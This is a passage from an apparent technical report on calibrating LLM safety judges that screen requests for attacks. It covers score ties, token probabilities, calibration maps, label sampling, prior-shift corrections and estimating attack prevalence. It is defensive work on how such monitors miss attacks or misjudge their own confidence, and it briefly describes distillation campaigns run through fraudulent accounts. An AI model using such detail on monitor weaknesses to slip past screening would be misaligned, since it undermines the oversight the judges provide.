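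A threshold can only separate requests that have different scores. With n distinct scores, the ROC curve has at most n + 1 points, including "block everything" and "block nothing". In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), three methods based on stated confidence gave 15 to 22 usable thresholds on mathematics problems, while a score read from inside the model gave 372. On coding problems, one method gave half of all answers its highest confidence, so no threshold could select fewer than half.

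The problem is worst for an operator who needs a low false-alarm rate. Suppose the imaginary judge stated a confidence instead of giving an exact score, and stated 95%, its highest value, for every request that would have scored 2.00 or more. The highest threshold that still blocks anything would then block 2.28% of harmless requests, or 22,727 a day, which exceeds the operator's limit of 0.30%. A threshold of 96% or 99% would block nothing. Blocking a random 13% of the requests rated 95% would meet the limit, but it would catch only 13% of attacks, compared with 89.5% for the exact score.

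Before choosing a false-alarm target, an operator can check whether it is achievable by running the judge on a few thousand harmless requests and counting how many receive the highest harm score. If 1% do, no threshold will give a false-alarm rate between zero and 1%.

### Ways to get a finer score

The simplest remedy, if the provider makes token probabilities available, is to use them to calculate a finer score than the single number the judge states. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a judge's most likely harm score for each of two requests is 8, with a probability of 60%. If the other 40% is on 9 for the first request and on 3 for the second, the averages are 8.4 and 6.0. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that keeping only the most likely score can discard such differences.

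Token probabilities can also bunch together, especially when a judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one such guard's token scores were at 0 or 1. With a false-alarm limit of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its catch rate. A guard that gave only a label had an ECE of 4.3% and a smooth range of scores. Michael and colleagues suggest this happens because the model is almost certain to repeat an answer once its written reasoning has named it, so the token probability no longer reflects how doubtful the case was. The effect isn't universal. In Safety-Flag, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason had a token ECE of 0.109, far better than the original's 0.368.

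Averaging several runs can also produce more distinct scores, as it did in the email experiment by Bista and colleagues. It also reduces random variation between runs. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, at least one in five repeated ratings differed from the judge's most common rating for the same text. But every run adds to the cost. Counting yes-or-no votes is less useful than averaging scores, because ten votes can give only 11 different results.

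The evidence on how well these methods rank errors is mixed. In Safety-Flag, agreement between five samples ranked errors worst for five of the six models. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) found the opposite with a model that classifies images of bowel tissue. The model stated only four distinct confidence values, 91% of image pairs were tied, and on one of two datasets stated confidence ranked errors no better than chance. Averaging it over five versions of the prompt helped a little, but agreement between answers ranked errors better. An operator therefore needs to compare the methods on labelled requests, using the actual judge.

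A second score can break ties with less computation, because only the tied requests need one. In the example above, about 23,700 requests a day (2.4% of traffic) share the top confidence of 95%. The operator could run the judge several more times on those requests, or send them to a different model, and block only the ones with the highest second scores. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) combines token probabilities, uncertainty measures and stated confidence to decide which moderation cases people should review.

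The second score could also come from a model trained to predict whether the judge's verdict is right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such models on datasets they had not been trained on. For every guardrail, the models were good at ranking right verdicts above wrong ones, but even the best had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206. Their output is therefore useful for ordering tied requests, but not as a probability.

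### What error rate is behind "90% confident"?

For answers given with a stated confidence of 90% or more, the tests by Sánchez and Tian and colleagues give these error rates:

| Model | Task | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Questions about documents | 5% |
| Fable 5 | The same, with irrelevant documents added | 11% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Questions about documents | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | Choosing the correct answer of two | 17% |
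| Llama-3.3-70B | Choosing the correct answer of two | 46% |

None of these tasks is safety judging. In Safety-Flag, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong in 46% of its verdicts, although its average token confidence, inferred from its accuracy and ECE, was about 90%. So models that were "90% confident" have been wrong anywhere from about 1 time in 20 to almost 1 in 2, depending on the model and the task.

A better judge would narrow this range, but there still wouldn't be one error rate for all traffic, because the rate depends on the attack share. Suppose a judge is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark in which half the requests are attacks. Of the requests it calls attacks with 90% confidence, 90% are attacks, so this verdict has a likelihood ratio of 9. Of those it calls harmless with 90% confidence, 10% are attacks, which is a likelihood ratio of 1/9. If the attack share changes and the judge gives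 each request the same verdict and confidence as before, Bayes' rule gives the new error rates:

| Attack share | Wrong when 90% confident of an attack | Wrong when 90% confident of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 92% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99.1% | 0.01% |

The same stated confidence is far too high for one verdict and far too low for the other. To stay calibrated, a judge would have to adjust its confidence by the right amount whenever the attack share changed, and the prompt experiments described earlier give little reason to expect that.

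Changing the task can also alter the error rate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, describe calibration as a property of a judge on a particular set of cases, not of the judge alone. They asked eight small models for the probability that an answer was correct, on tasks from arithmetic to summarizing. Before any correction, Brier scores ranged from 0.125 to 0.875 and averaged 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would score by always stating 50%.

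An operator who uses stated confidence directly in the expected-cost rule can therefore make the wrong decision. At a cost ratio of 50, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above 1.96%. When 0.1% of requests are attacks, a request that the judge in the last table labels "attack, 90% confident" has a 0.9% probability of being an attack, so the system should let it pass. When 1% are attacks, the probability for the same verdict is 8.3%, and the system should block the request.

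## Turning a judge's score into a probability with labelled traffic

The expected-cost rule requires the real probability that a request is an attack, and a judge's stated confidence is often far from it. An operator can instead estimate that probability by labelling a sample of the service's own traffic and fitting a map from score to probability. The operator then corrects for any difference between the sample's mix and the live mix, and checks the result on traffic not used in the fit.

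Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for the operator's own traffic. 0DIN's *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic*, a guide for users of a commercial guardrail, advises against them because handmade jailbreaks look nothing like everyday prompts. The guardrail's developers also trained it on some public datasets, so testing on those would overstate its accuracy. 0DIN asks for at least 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, or 1,000 of each to distinguish a 2% false-alarm rate from a 5% one.

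### Drawing the sample

At an attack share of 0.1%, 10,000 random requests contain about 10 attacks, so finding 100 attacks would take about 100,000 labels. Sampling more heavily at high scores, where attacks are common, reduces the number of labels needed. Each labelled request is then weighted by one divided by its chance of selection, so a request that had a 1 in 195 chance counts as 195 requests.

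Here is one way to spend 10,000 labels on a day of the imaginary service's traffic:

| Score | Requests | Labelled | Weight | Attacks expected in sample | Attacks after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.75 or more | 3,892 | 2,000 | 1.95 | 460 | 895 |
| 2.00 to 2.75 | 19,812 | 3,000 | 6.6 | 12 | 82 |
| Below 2.00 | 976,296 | 5,000 | 195 | 0.1 | 23 |

The sample should contain about 472 attacks instead of 10. On average the weighted totals match the whole day's traffic, but individual samples vary. About nine times in ten, the lowest band will contain no sampled attacks, and the estimated catch rate will be around 92%, slightly above the true 89.5%. If one attack turns up there, it counts as 195 attacks, and the estimate drops to about 76%. Pooling several days of labels makes such jumps smaller.

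Pinterest uses this kind of sampling every day to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. A small constant added to the score gives every item some chance of selection. Compared with sampling by views alone, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold.

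Sampling can favor high scores too much. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling by the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. When they sampled by the score's fourth power instead, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) proposes choosing items in batches and adjusting the sampling as labels come in.

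Some operators label only the requests that the judge flagged, since reviewers read those anyway. This causes what medical researchers call verification bias, which arises when only people who test positive get the definitive test. At the imaginary service, the operator would correctly find that 23% of flags are attacks, but the labels would include none of the 105 daily misses, so the measured catch rate would be 100%. The operator would also have no evidence about requests scoring just below 2.75, which it would need to decide whether to lower the threshold.

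### Errors in the labels

Weighting magnifies labelling mistakes. At the error rate used in the earlier example, 1 harmless request in 1,000, labellers would wrongly mark about five of the 5,000 requests from the lowest band as attacks. Each counts as 195, so those five mistakes would nearly double the estimated number of attacks. Five requests are quick to recheck. Similarly, when Pinterest's estimate moves unexpectedly, the company sends the violations that most influence it to experts.

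Mistakes on borderline requests are harder to fix because there are more of them. Suppose labellers mark 2% of the harmless requests near the threshold as attacks. Then at least 2% of requests at any score in that region will be labelled attacks, even where real attacks are almost absent. At a cost ratio of 50, the service blocks requests whose estimated attack probability is above 1.96%, so it would block the whole region. Missed attacks distort the estimate less. If labellers overlook 10% of attacks at every score, a true probability of 2% appears as 1.8%.

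A majority vote of three reviewers is more reliable than a single reviewer's label. On two of Pinterest's policies, it raised the catch rate by about 3 percentage points and cut false alarms by 1.9 and 1.3 points, measured against experts' labels. A majority vote of three language models came close to a single human reviewer, with an F1 score 1.8 points lower on one policy and 0.6 points lower on the other. An operator who labels traffic with a language model should use a different model from the judge, because a model that repeats the judge's mistakes will make the judge look accurate. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) checks other labels against a reference set labelled by experts.

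Sampling at high scores may also counter the labellers' tendency to miss rare attacks, since attacks make up nearly 5% of this sample. The operator should shuffle the three bands together and hide the scores so that labellers can't use them to guess the answer.

### Fitting the map

Of the three usual methods, the more flexible ones need more labels. Two of the three work on log-odds. A score of 95%, for example, has odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94.

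**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature, chosen to best fit the labels. A temperature of 2 turns log-odds of 2.94 into 1.47, so 95% becomes 81%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling the simplest and fastest of the methods it tested, and often the most effective. It needs few labels because there is only one number to estimate. But it always leaves 50% at 50%, so it can't correct a judge that leans towards one verdict.

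**Platt scaling** multiplies the log-odds (or a raw score) by one number and adds another. The second number lets it correct a leaning. For the imaginary judge, the ideal map in live traffic is

log-odds of an attack = 4 × score − 14.9.

A straight line is exactly right here because the scores of attacks and harmless requests follow normal distributions with the same spread. The spreads may differ when one class is much rarer than the other, according to *Probability calibration*, a section of the guide to the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Platt scaling suits small samples, but it can fail on very small ones. When Afrin and Shihab fitted it to 24 answers at a time, the slope was close to zero in a fifth of cases, which gives every answer almost the same probability.

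**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled requests by score and averages the labels of neighbors wherever a higher score has a lower attack rate. If six requests in order of score have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, their fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The fitted zeros and ones show how easily the method overfits. According to scikit-learn's documentation, it does at least as well as Platt scaling with more than about 1,000 examples. That figure can't apply to random live traffic, where 1,000 requests would include about one attack.

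None of these methods improves the ranking of requests. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope keep requests in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change. Isotonic regression can only lose information, by giving the same probability to requests that had different scores.

The operator can use the probability in calculations. If the cost ratio rises from 50 to 100, for example, the cut-off falls from 1.96% to 0.99%, and the operator can apply it without relabelling any traffic.

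### Correcting for the sample's mix

Probabilities calibrated on a half-and-half set are, as shown earlier, far too high for live traffic. The correction follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds in the labelled set = likelihood ratio × prior odds in the labelled set

odds in live traffic = likelihood ratio × prior odds in live traffic

The prior odds are the odds before the score. If attacks and harmless requests each look the same in both places, the likelihood ratio is the same too. Dividing one line by the other removes it:

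**odds in live traffic = odds in the labelled set × (live prior odds ÷ labelled-set prior odds).**

Elkan proved an equivalent formula. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives it for any number of classes. The formula multiplies each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to one. In one of the paper's simulations, a neural network trained on equal-sized classes was right 90.1% of the time on data where one class made up 10%. Correcting its probabilities with the true shares raised that to 94.0%.

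Suppose the imaginary judge gives a request a 95% probability of being an attack, calibrated on a half-and-half set. That is odds of 19 to 1, and the set's prior odds are 1 to 1. If one in 1,000 live requests is an attack, the live prior odds are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 19 to 999, a probability of 1.9%. This is just under the 1.96% cut-off, so the service should let the request through. A block would require a probability of at least 95.2% on the half-and-half set.

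Small errors in probabilities near 100% become large after the correction. A calibrated 99% becomes 9%, while 99.9% becomes 50%. The two differ by less than one percentage point on the benchmark, so mistaking one for the other would barely change the expected calibration error there. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that an error in log-odds stays the same size when the prior changes, although the error in probability can grow or shrink. The formula can't fix bad calibration, and *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) calibrates the classifier before adjusting for new shares.

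The correction applies only to sets assembled by label, such as 500 attacks and 500 harmless requests. Saerens and colleagues state this condition. For the sample in the table above, the operator instead chose requests by score. Among requests with the same score, the share of attacks in the sample is the same as in live traffic, so the fitted probabilities need no further correction. An operator who saw that 4.7% of the sample were attacks and "corrected" to 0.1% would cut every request's odds about 50-fold. The service would then block only at scores above about 3.72, and its catch rate would fall from 89.5% to 61%.

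The formula also fails if the attacks or the harmless requests differ between the two places. One warning sign is a change in the area under the ROC curve. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) shows that a change in the share alone leaves the area the same, so a difference too large to be chance means something else has changed. However, an unchanged area doesn't prove that only the share has changed.

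### Checking the result

The operator should set aside some labelled requests before fitting the map, then compare predicted with observed attack rates on them. The usual ten equal-width bins are almost useless for this. In the imaginary service's live traffic, more than 99.8% of requests have a probability below 10%, so they would all fall into the first bin, along with the cut-off.

Checking a narrow band around the cut-off is better. About 3,350 requests a day have a predicted probability between 1% and 4%. If the map is right, labelling 2,000 of them should reveal about 39 attacks, or 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4% to 2.7%. That is precise enough to show whether the threshold is roughly in the right place. 0DIN recommends repeating the calibration about once a quarter and after every update to the guardrail.

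### Can an operator reuse a map from another domain?

Labelling is expensive, so an operator might want to fit a map on one product and use it on another. Afrin and Shihab tested this in September 2026 with 13 judges that rated whether answers were correct on eight kinds of task. In the main experiment, they fitted a map for each of eight small judges on one task and tested it on another, for every ordered pair of tasks, which made 448 transfers. The table compares the Brier score after each correction with the score of the uncorrected confidence, which averaged 0.41.

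| Map | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt, from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic, from one other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature, from all other tasks together | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt, then a correction for an estimated new share | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature, from 16 labels on the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

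Sixteen labels from the new task helped more than any map borrowed from another task. Borrowed maps were also riskier for better judges. With four somewhat larger models, a borrowed Platt map made 55% of transfers worse, probably because the models' confidence already needed less correction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, showed the same pattern.

In simulations where only the share of correct answers changed, correcting with the true share cut the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.173. The correction did poorly between real tasks, where the answers themselves also changed, so that result doesn't show that the formula is wrong. Unlabelled data alone can't show what probability a score should stand for on a new task. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two hypothetical tasks that have identical inputs and scores, but a quarter of the answers are right in one and three-quarters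 in the other. A method that uses only unlabelled data has to give the same probability for both, so it must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on one of them.

A map that improves probabilities can still worsen decisions if the threshold isn't changed. In one test, the system accepted answers with a confidence of at least 50%. A Platt map fitted on other tasks lowered many scores below 50%, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37% and the average loss from decisions rose by more than 40%.

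A safety judge needs labels from each product, but 16 per product is too few, because 16 random requests from the imaginary service would almost certainly include no attacks.

### When nobody may read the traffic

Some operators can't label live traffic because they have promised customers that no person will read it. *CorrectGuard*, published by Microsoft researchers in October 2026, offers a partial substitute in the form of a second model that estimates whether a guardrail's verdict is right. This model is trained on labelled public data and needs no access to the guardrail's internals.

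The researchers tested this on three guardrails and 13 datasets. IBM's Granite Guardian gave the right verdict 58% of the time. GPT-5.4, shown ten labelled examples, could tell right verdicts from wrong ones 84% of the time. Depending on the guardrail, the best model that produced a score kept between 38% and 52% of verdicts, and 15% of those it kept were wrong.

Because these scores are poorly calibrated, they can't replace labelled traffic in the expected-cost rule, but they can help choose which verdicts to send to a stronger model. This selection may work less well in practice than in the tests. The two methods that most helped Granite Guardian improved on its verdicts in 11 of the 13 datasets, but one of the exceptions was OpenOrca, the only dataset with no harmful requests and so the most like ordinary traffic.

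## Estimating the current share of attacks

An operator needs the current attack share to correct a judge's probabilities or to place a threshold on a raw score, but can't observe it directly. The judge's logs show only the flag rate, the fraction of requests that scored at or above the threshold, so the operator has to estimate the attack share from that rate.

### Why the flag rate is not the attack share

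Flags include both caught attacks and false alarms:

flag rate = attack share × catch rate + (1 − attack share) × false-alarm rate.

On an ordinary day the imaginary service flags 0.39% of requests, although only 0.1% are attacks. Using the flag rate as an estimate would overstate the attack share almost fourfold. It would also understate growth in attacks. When attacks rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1% of requests, the flag rate only triples, to 1.19%, because the number of false alarms hardly changes.

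When attacks are common, the flag rate underestimates their share. At an attack share of 5%, the flag rate is 4.8%, because missed attacks outnumber false alarms. At a share of 2.8%, the two errors are equal in number, so the flag rate matches the attack share.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. If a judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the fraction it marks correct is too high when the true fraction is below 75% and too low when the true fraction is above 75%.

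### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for estimates of how common a disease is, based on an imperfect test. It follows from the equation above, which can also be written as

flag rate = false-alarm rate + attack share × (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Solving for the attack share gives

**attack share = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate).**

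If the imaginary service's flag rate rises to 1.19%, the estimate is (1.19% − 0.30%) ÷ (89.5% − 0.30%), or 1.0%, which is correct.

The correction is much less reliable when attacks are rare. At a true share of 0.1%, false alarms account for 0.30 percentage points of the 0.39% flag rate, so a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate changes the estimate a lot. An operator who believes the false-alarm rate is 0.35% instead of 0.30% would estimate the share of attacks at 0.04%, less than half the true value. With an assumed rate of 0.40%, the estimate would be negative. Errors in the catch rate matter far less. Assuming a catch rate of 80% instead of 89.5% gives an estimate of 0.11%.

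One remedy is to count flags at a stricter threshold than the one that blocks requests. At a threshold of 3.50, the judge's false-alarm rate is 0.023% and its catch rate is 69.1%, so about three-quarters of the requests above that score are attacks. Overestimating the false-alarm rate by a sixth, as in the example above, then gives an estimated attack share of 0.094%.

A change in the attack share is easier to estimate than the share itself. If the flag rate rises from 0.39% to 1.19% between two days while the false-alarm rate stays the same, the attack share has risen by about 0.9 percentage points. This holds whether the false-alarm rate is 0.30% or 0.35%. The operator can be confident that the share has risen sharply without knowing whether it started at 0.04% or 0.1%.

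### How uncertain is the estimate?

A confidence interval based only on the number of requests would be far too narrow, because the operator also has to estimate both error rates from labelled examples. Lee and colleagues include all three sources of uncertainty. In this report's terms, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[F(1 − F) ÷ n + (1 − S)² × A(1 − A) ÷ h + S² × C(1 − C) ÷ k] ÷ (C − A)².

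F is the flag rate among n requests, and S is the estimated attack share. A is the false-alarm rate measured on h labelled harmless requests, and C is the catch rate measured on k labelled attacks. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for limited samples, such as adding one right and one wrong verdict to each labelled group. They cut off the interval at 0 and 100%.

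Here are the intervals for one day of the imaginary service's traffic, with 500 labelled attacks in each case:

| True attack share | Labelled harmless requests | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0 to 0.21% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.06% to 0.14% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.87% to 1.12% |
| 5% | 10,000 | 4.8% to 5.2% |

In the first row, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate contributes about 99% of the variance. Collecting a month of traffic instead of a day would barely narrow the interval, because the same uncertain false-alarm rate goes into every day's estimate. In the last row, uncertainty about the catch rate contributes the most.

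The best way to divide the labels therefore depends on the attack share. For a fixed number of labels, the variance is lowest with about 180 harmless requests per attack when the share is 0.1%, and 3.4 per attack when it is 5%. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, such as 10 of each type, and using its error rates to divide the remaining labels. For a safety judge, the pilot must be much larger, because 10 harmless requests would almost certainly include no false alarms.

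Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen estimate partly because its labelled set doesn't need the same attack share as live traffic. Alternatives such as prediction-powered inference, which combines a few human labels with many model verdicts, can have lower variance, but they can become biased when the labelled set and the test set differ.

If reviewers can label some of the day's flags, there is a better method for rare attacks. The flag rate multiplied by flag precision is the fraction of requests that are caught attacks, so

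attack share = flag rate × flag precision ÷ catch rate.

Suppose reviewers label a random 1,000 of the day's 3,892 flags and find 230 attacks. Using a catch rate measured on 500 attacks, they estimate the share at 0.1%, with an interval of roughly 0.09% to 0.11%. This interval is much narrower than the Rogan-Gladen interval with 100,000 harmless labels, because the reviewers estimate false alarms from the day's own flags instead of predicting them from an earlier sample. The catch rate still has to come from a sample that includes requests the judge passed.

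Rogan-Gladen remains useful between rounds of labelling. It needs no new labels, so an operator can recalculate it every hour.

### Using every score instead of only the flags

The flag rate counts a score of 2.75 the same as a score of 5, although a 5 is far stronger evidence of an attack. Saerens and colleagues, whose formula for changing the prior appears in the previous section, also gave a way to estimate the new share from all the scores. It uses expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for estimating something that depends on unobserved labels.

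The operator needs a calibrated probability for each request, and the attack share for which those probabilities were right. The steps are:

1. Take that old share as the first estimate.
2. Use the prior-odds formula to convert every request's probability to the current estimate of the share.
3. Average the converted probabilities. The average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

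This works because accurate probabilities add up to the expected number of attacks. If the estimated share is too low, the probabilities calculated from it average more than that estimate, so the next estimate is higher.

Suppose the imaginary service calibrated its probabilities when 0.1% of requests were attacks, and the share is now 1%. The first average is 0.64%, which is too low because the probabilities are still calibrated for a share of 0.1%. Converting them to a share of 0.64% raises a request with a 2% probability to about 12%, and the new average over all requests is 0.91%. Repeating the conversion gives 0.98%, and the estimate then settles at 1.0% without anyone labelling the new traffic.

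Lipton and colleagues proposed another method, black-box shift estimation, in 2018. It needs only the classifier's verdicts, so it also works for a judge that gives no usable probabilities. The operator first uses labelled data to build a confusion matrix, a table of how often the judge gives each verdict to each true class. The rate of each verdict in live traffic is the sum, over all classes, of the class's share multiplied by how often the judge gives that class the verdict. With as many verdicts as classes, the operator can usually solve these equations for the shares.

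For two classes, the solution is the Rogan-Gladen formula. The general version is useful when a judge sorts requests into several types of harm, because it can correct for frequent confusion between types.

Both methods assume a pure share shift, in which attacks become more or less common while the scores of attacks and of harmless requests each keep the same distribution. Suppose the service launches a feature for writing crime fiction, and the false-alarm rate doubles to 0.60% while the attack share stays at 0.1%. The flag rate rises to 0.69%, and Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates gives an attack share of 0.44%. EM can make the same kind of mistake because it also relies on the old score distributions. An operator therefore has to test the assumption separately. Labelling a few hundred of the new flags would quickly reveal the problem in this example.

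### A test on typed decision models

In October 2026, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem tested how much a change in class shares harms real models and how much EM helps (*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, 2026). A typed decision model returns probabilities for a list of options that the caller defines, without generating text. The main model in the study was Jev, a commercial product whose vendor describes it as calibrated. The researchers compared it with DeBERTa-v3-large, an older classifier they trained on labels for each task.

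None of the five public datasets contained attack traffic. Two contained requests to digital assistants, one financial news, one hateful and offensive posts, and one questions sorted by type. Their classes were also far more common than attacks usually are. Hate speech, for example, made up 31% of the posts dataset's development set.

To simulate a shift, the researchers drew new class shares at random, centred on those in the training data, then resampled the test items to match. The main tests used 50 moderate shifts. Resampling kept the items within each class the same, so by design only the class shares changed.

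Calibration worsened only slightly under moderate shifts. After allowing for the effect of resampling, expected calibration error rose by less than 1.5 percentage points on average for most models and datasets. The error grew more under stronger shifts. Jev's error on hateful posts rose by 2.5 points, compared with 0.7 for DeBERTa.

**Threshold risk** was the error rate among answers whose confidence reached a fixed threshold. Each model's threshold was set to accept the most confident 80% of its answers on the development data. Across 200 moderate shifts, Jev's risk rose on average from 20.5% to 20.9% on financial news and from 3.1% to 3.9% on question types. DeBERTa's risk changed by at most 0.3 points on any dataset. The share of answers accepted changed by less than 2 points for either model.

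Financial news was the only dataset in the main tests where Jev's calibration and threshold risk worsened significantly more than DeBERTa's. The gap was 1.7 points for calibration and 2.5 points for threshold risk. Iqbal and colleagues give this result little weight because they had used that dataset in early checks of the method, and because the calibration gap shrank to 0.4 points when they averaged over 2,000 shifts.

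The small averages are little reassurance to an operator facing one particular shift. On hateful posts, the difference between the two models' changes in calibration error varied across shifts with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. A rise in attacks from 0.1% to 5% of requests would also multiply the prior odds of an attack by about 53, which, as shown earlier, can greatly change the error rate at a given stated confidence.

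#### How much EM helped

EM requires the share of attacks at which a model's probabilities are correct. Jev had no training data for these tasks, so the researchers used the average of its predictions on the development data, which requires no labels. They call this average Jev's implicit prior.

With that starting point, EM lowered Jev's calibration error under shift by 2.7 points on financial news and 1.8 points on hateful posts, the two datasets where the error was highest. It made no significant difference on the other three datasets.

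Using labelled data helped far more than EM alone. On hateful posts, Jev's average calibration error under shift was 0.271 without correction and 0.254 after EM. It fell to 0.071 when the researchers first recalibrated Jev on labelled development data and then applied EM.

The likely reason is that most of the error had nothing to do with the shift. Jev's error on hateful posts was already 0.279 on the original test set, where it gave 45.5% of posts a confidence of at least 90% but was right about only 67.4% of them. EM changes the assumed class shares, but it can't show whether the model's "90% confident" verdicts are right 90% or 67% of the time, which labels can.

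Starting EM from the true class shares made it worse. On financial news and hateful posts, every model that hadn't been trained on the task ended up with a higher calibration error than it had without correction. On hateful posts, the three typed decision models gave hate speech an average probability of 44% to 58%, although only 31% of posts were hate speech. If EM starts from 31%, it treats the models' bias towards hate speech as a real increase in hate speech. An operator with an uncalibrated judge should therefore start EM from the judge's average prediction on earlier traffic, or preferably calibrate the judge first.

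Rounding can also make EM fail. Jev's probabilities are rounded to two decimal places, and it gave the correct answer a probability of zero on between 0.4% and 7% of test items. A probability of zero stays zero when EM multiplies it by a new prior. A safety judge that rounded in the same way would output zero for every request with less than a 0.5% chance of being an attack, which includes most requests on a service where attacks are rare. If attacks became ten times as common, some of those requests would be worth blocking, but EM could not identify them.

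### Published figures on malicious use

A figure published by another service can mislead an operator who has no labels and uses it as a starting estimate, because published figures count different things. A share of requests can be very different from a share of sessions, accounts or revenue.

Suppose the imaginary service's million daily requests come from 200,000 sessions and 50,000 accounts. The same 1,000 attacks could come from a few persistent attackers or from many people who each try once:

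| Unit | 10 accounts make 20 attacks in each of 50 sessions | 1,000 accounts make one attack each |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of sessions | 0.025% | 0.5% |
| Share of accounts | 0.02% | 2% |

Setting the threshold for a judge that scores single requests requires the share of requests that are attacks. If the judge scores whole conversations, the relevant figure is the share of sessions that contain an attack. The share of accounts that send attacks matters for decisions about suspending users.

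**Requests.** The closest published figure is TWGuard's minimum of about 0.2%, mentioned earlier. It counts distinct prompts, so an attacker who sent the same prompt a thousand times would add only one to the total. If researchers label public chat logs with a classifier, the result is a flag rate and needs the same correction as any other flag rate.

Anthropic (2026) reports on its transparency page that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. The page doesn't give the total number of accounts, so these figures don't show what share it banned. The bans also cover every kind of breach, including use from unsupported regions, so many of the banned accounts may never have sent a harmful request. Anthropic overturned about 11% of the bans that people appealed, but this isn't a false-alarm rate for all bans, because people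 appealed only about 3.5% of them and those who did were probably not typical.

A small number of accounts can send many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI laboratories to train their models on Claude's answers. The laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, or nearly 700 per account. The 24,000 accounts are equal to about 0.2% of the number Anthropic banned in the first half of the year. Many of the exchanges could look harmless individually, so even a very good safety judge might not flag them.

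**Revenue.** The largest published share comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26, for its planned public stock offering. Van Ess's *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* (2026) reports the company's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms. Anthropic had booked this revenue before it restricted or ended their access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that an amended filing on November 2 repeated the estimate and gave total revenue for the period as $33.2 billion. These customers therefore paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

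It would be a mistake to use 5% to 7% as the attack share in a threshold formula. Three things could make it too high:

- It covers breaches of commercial terms as well as harmful use.
- It appears to count everything these customers paid, including for requests that broke no rule.
- Customers who pay more count for more, so a few large accounts could produce most of the total.

On the other hand, the estimate covers only customers whom Anthropic identified, and attackers on free accounts bring in no revenue. For the imaginary service, using 5% instead of the true 0.1% would overstate every request's odds of being an attack by a factor of about 53.

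**Case studies.** Companies also publish accounts of particular operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Such cases can help an operator decide what to look for and judge how much harm a missed attack might do. But the operator can't calculate the share of attacks from them without a count of all the traffic in which the company found them.

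Published request shares are best used as a rough first guess. A new service could plan its labelling for an attack share between 0.1% and 1%, then replace that guess once reviewers have labelled a few hundred requests it flagged and checked a sample of those it passed.

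## Moving the threshold when the share of attacks changes

When attacks become more common, the operator of the imaginary service should lower the block threshold, because the same score now means a higher probability of an attack. A score of 2.75 means a 2% chance of an attack when 0.1% of requests are attacks, 17% when 1% are, and 51% when 5% are. At a cost ratio of 50, the cut-off stays at a 1.96% probability because it depends only on the costs, so lower scores now reach it.

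| Attack share | Best threshold | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flag precision | Harmless requests blocked per day | Attacks missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
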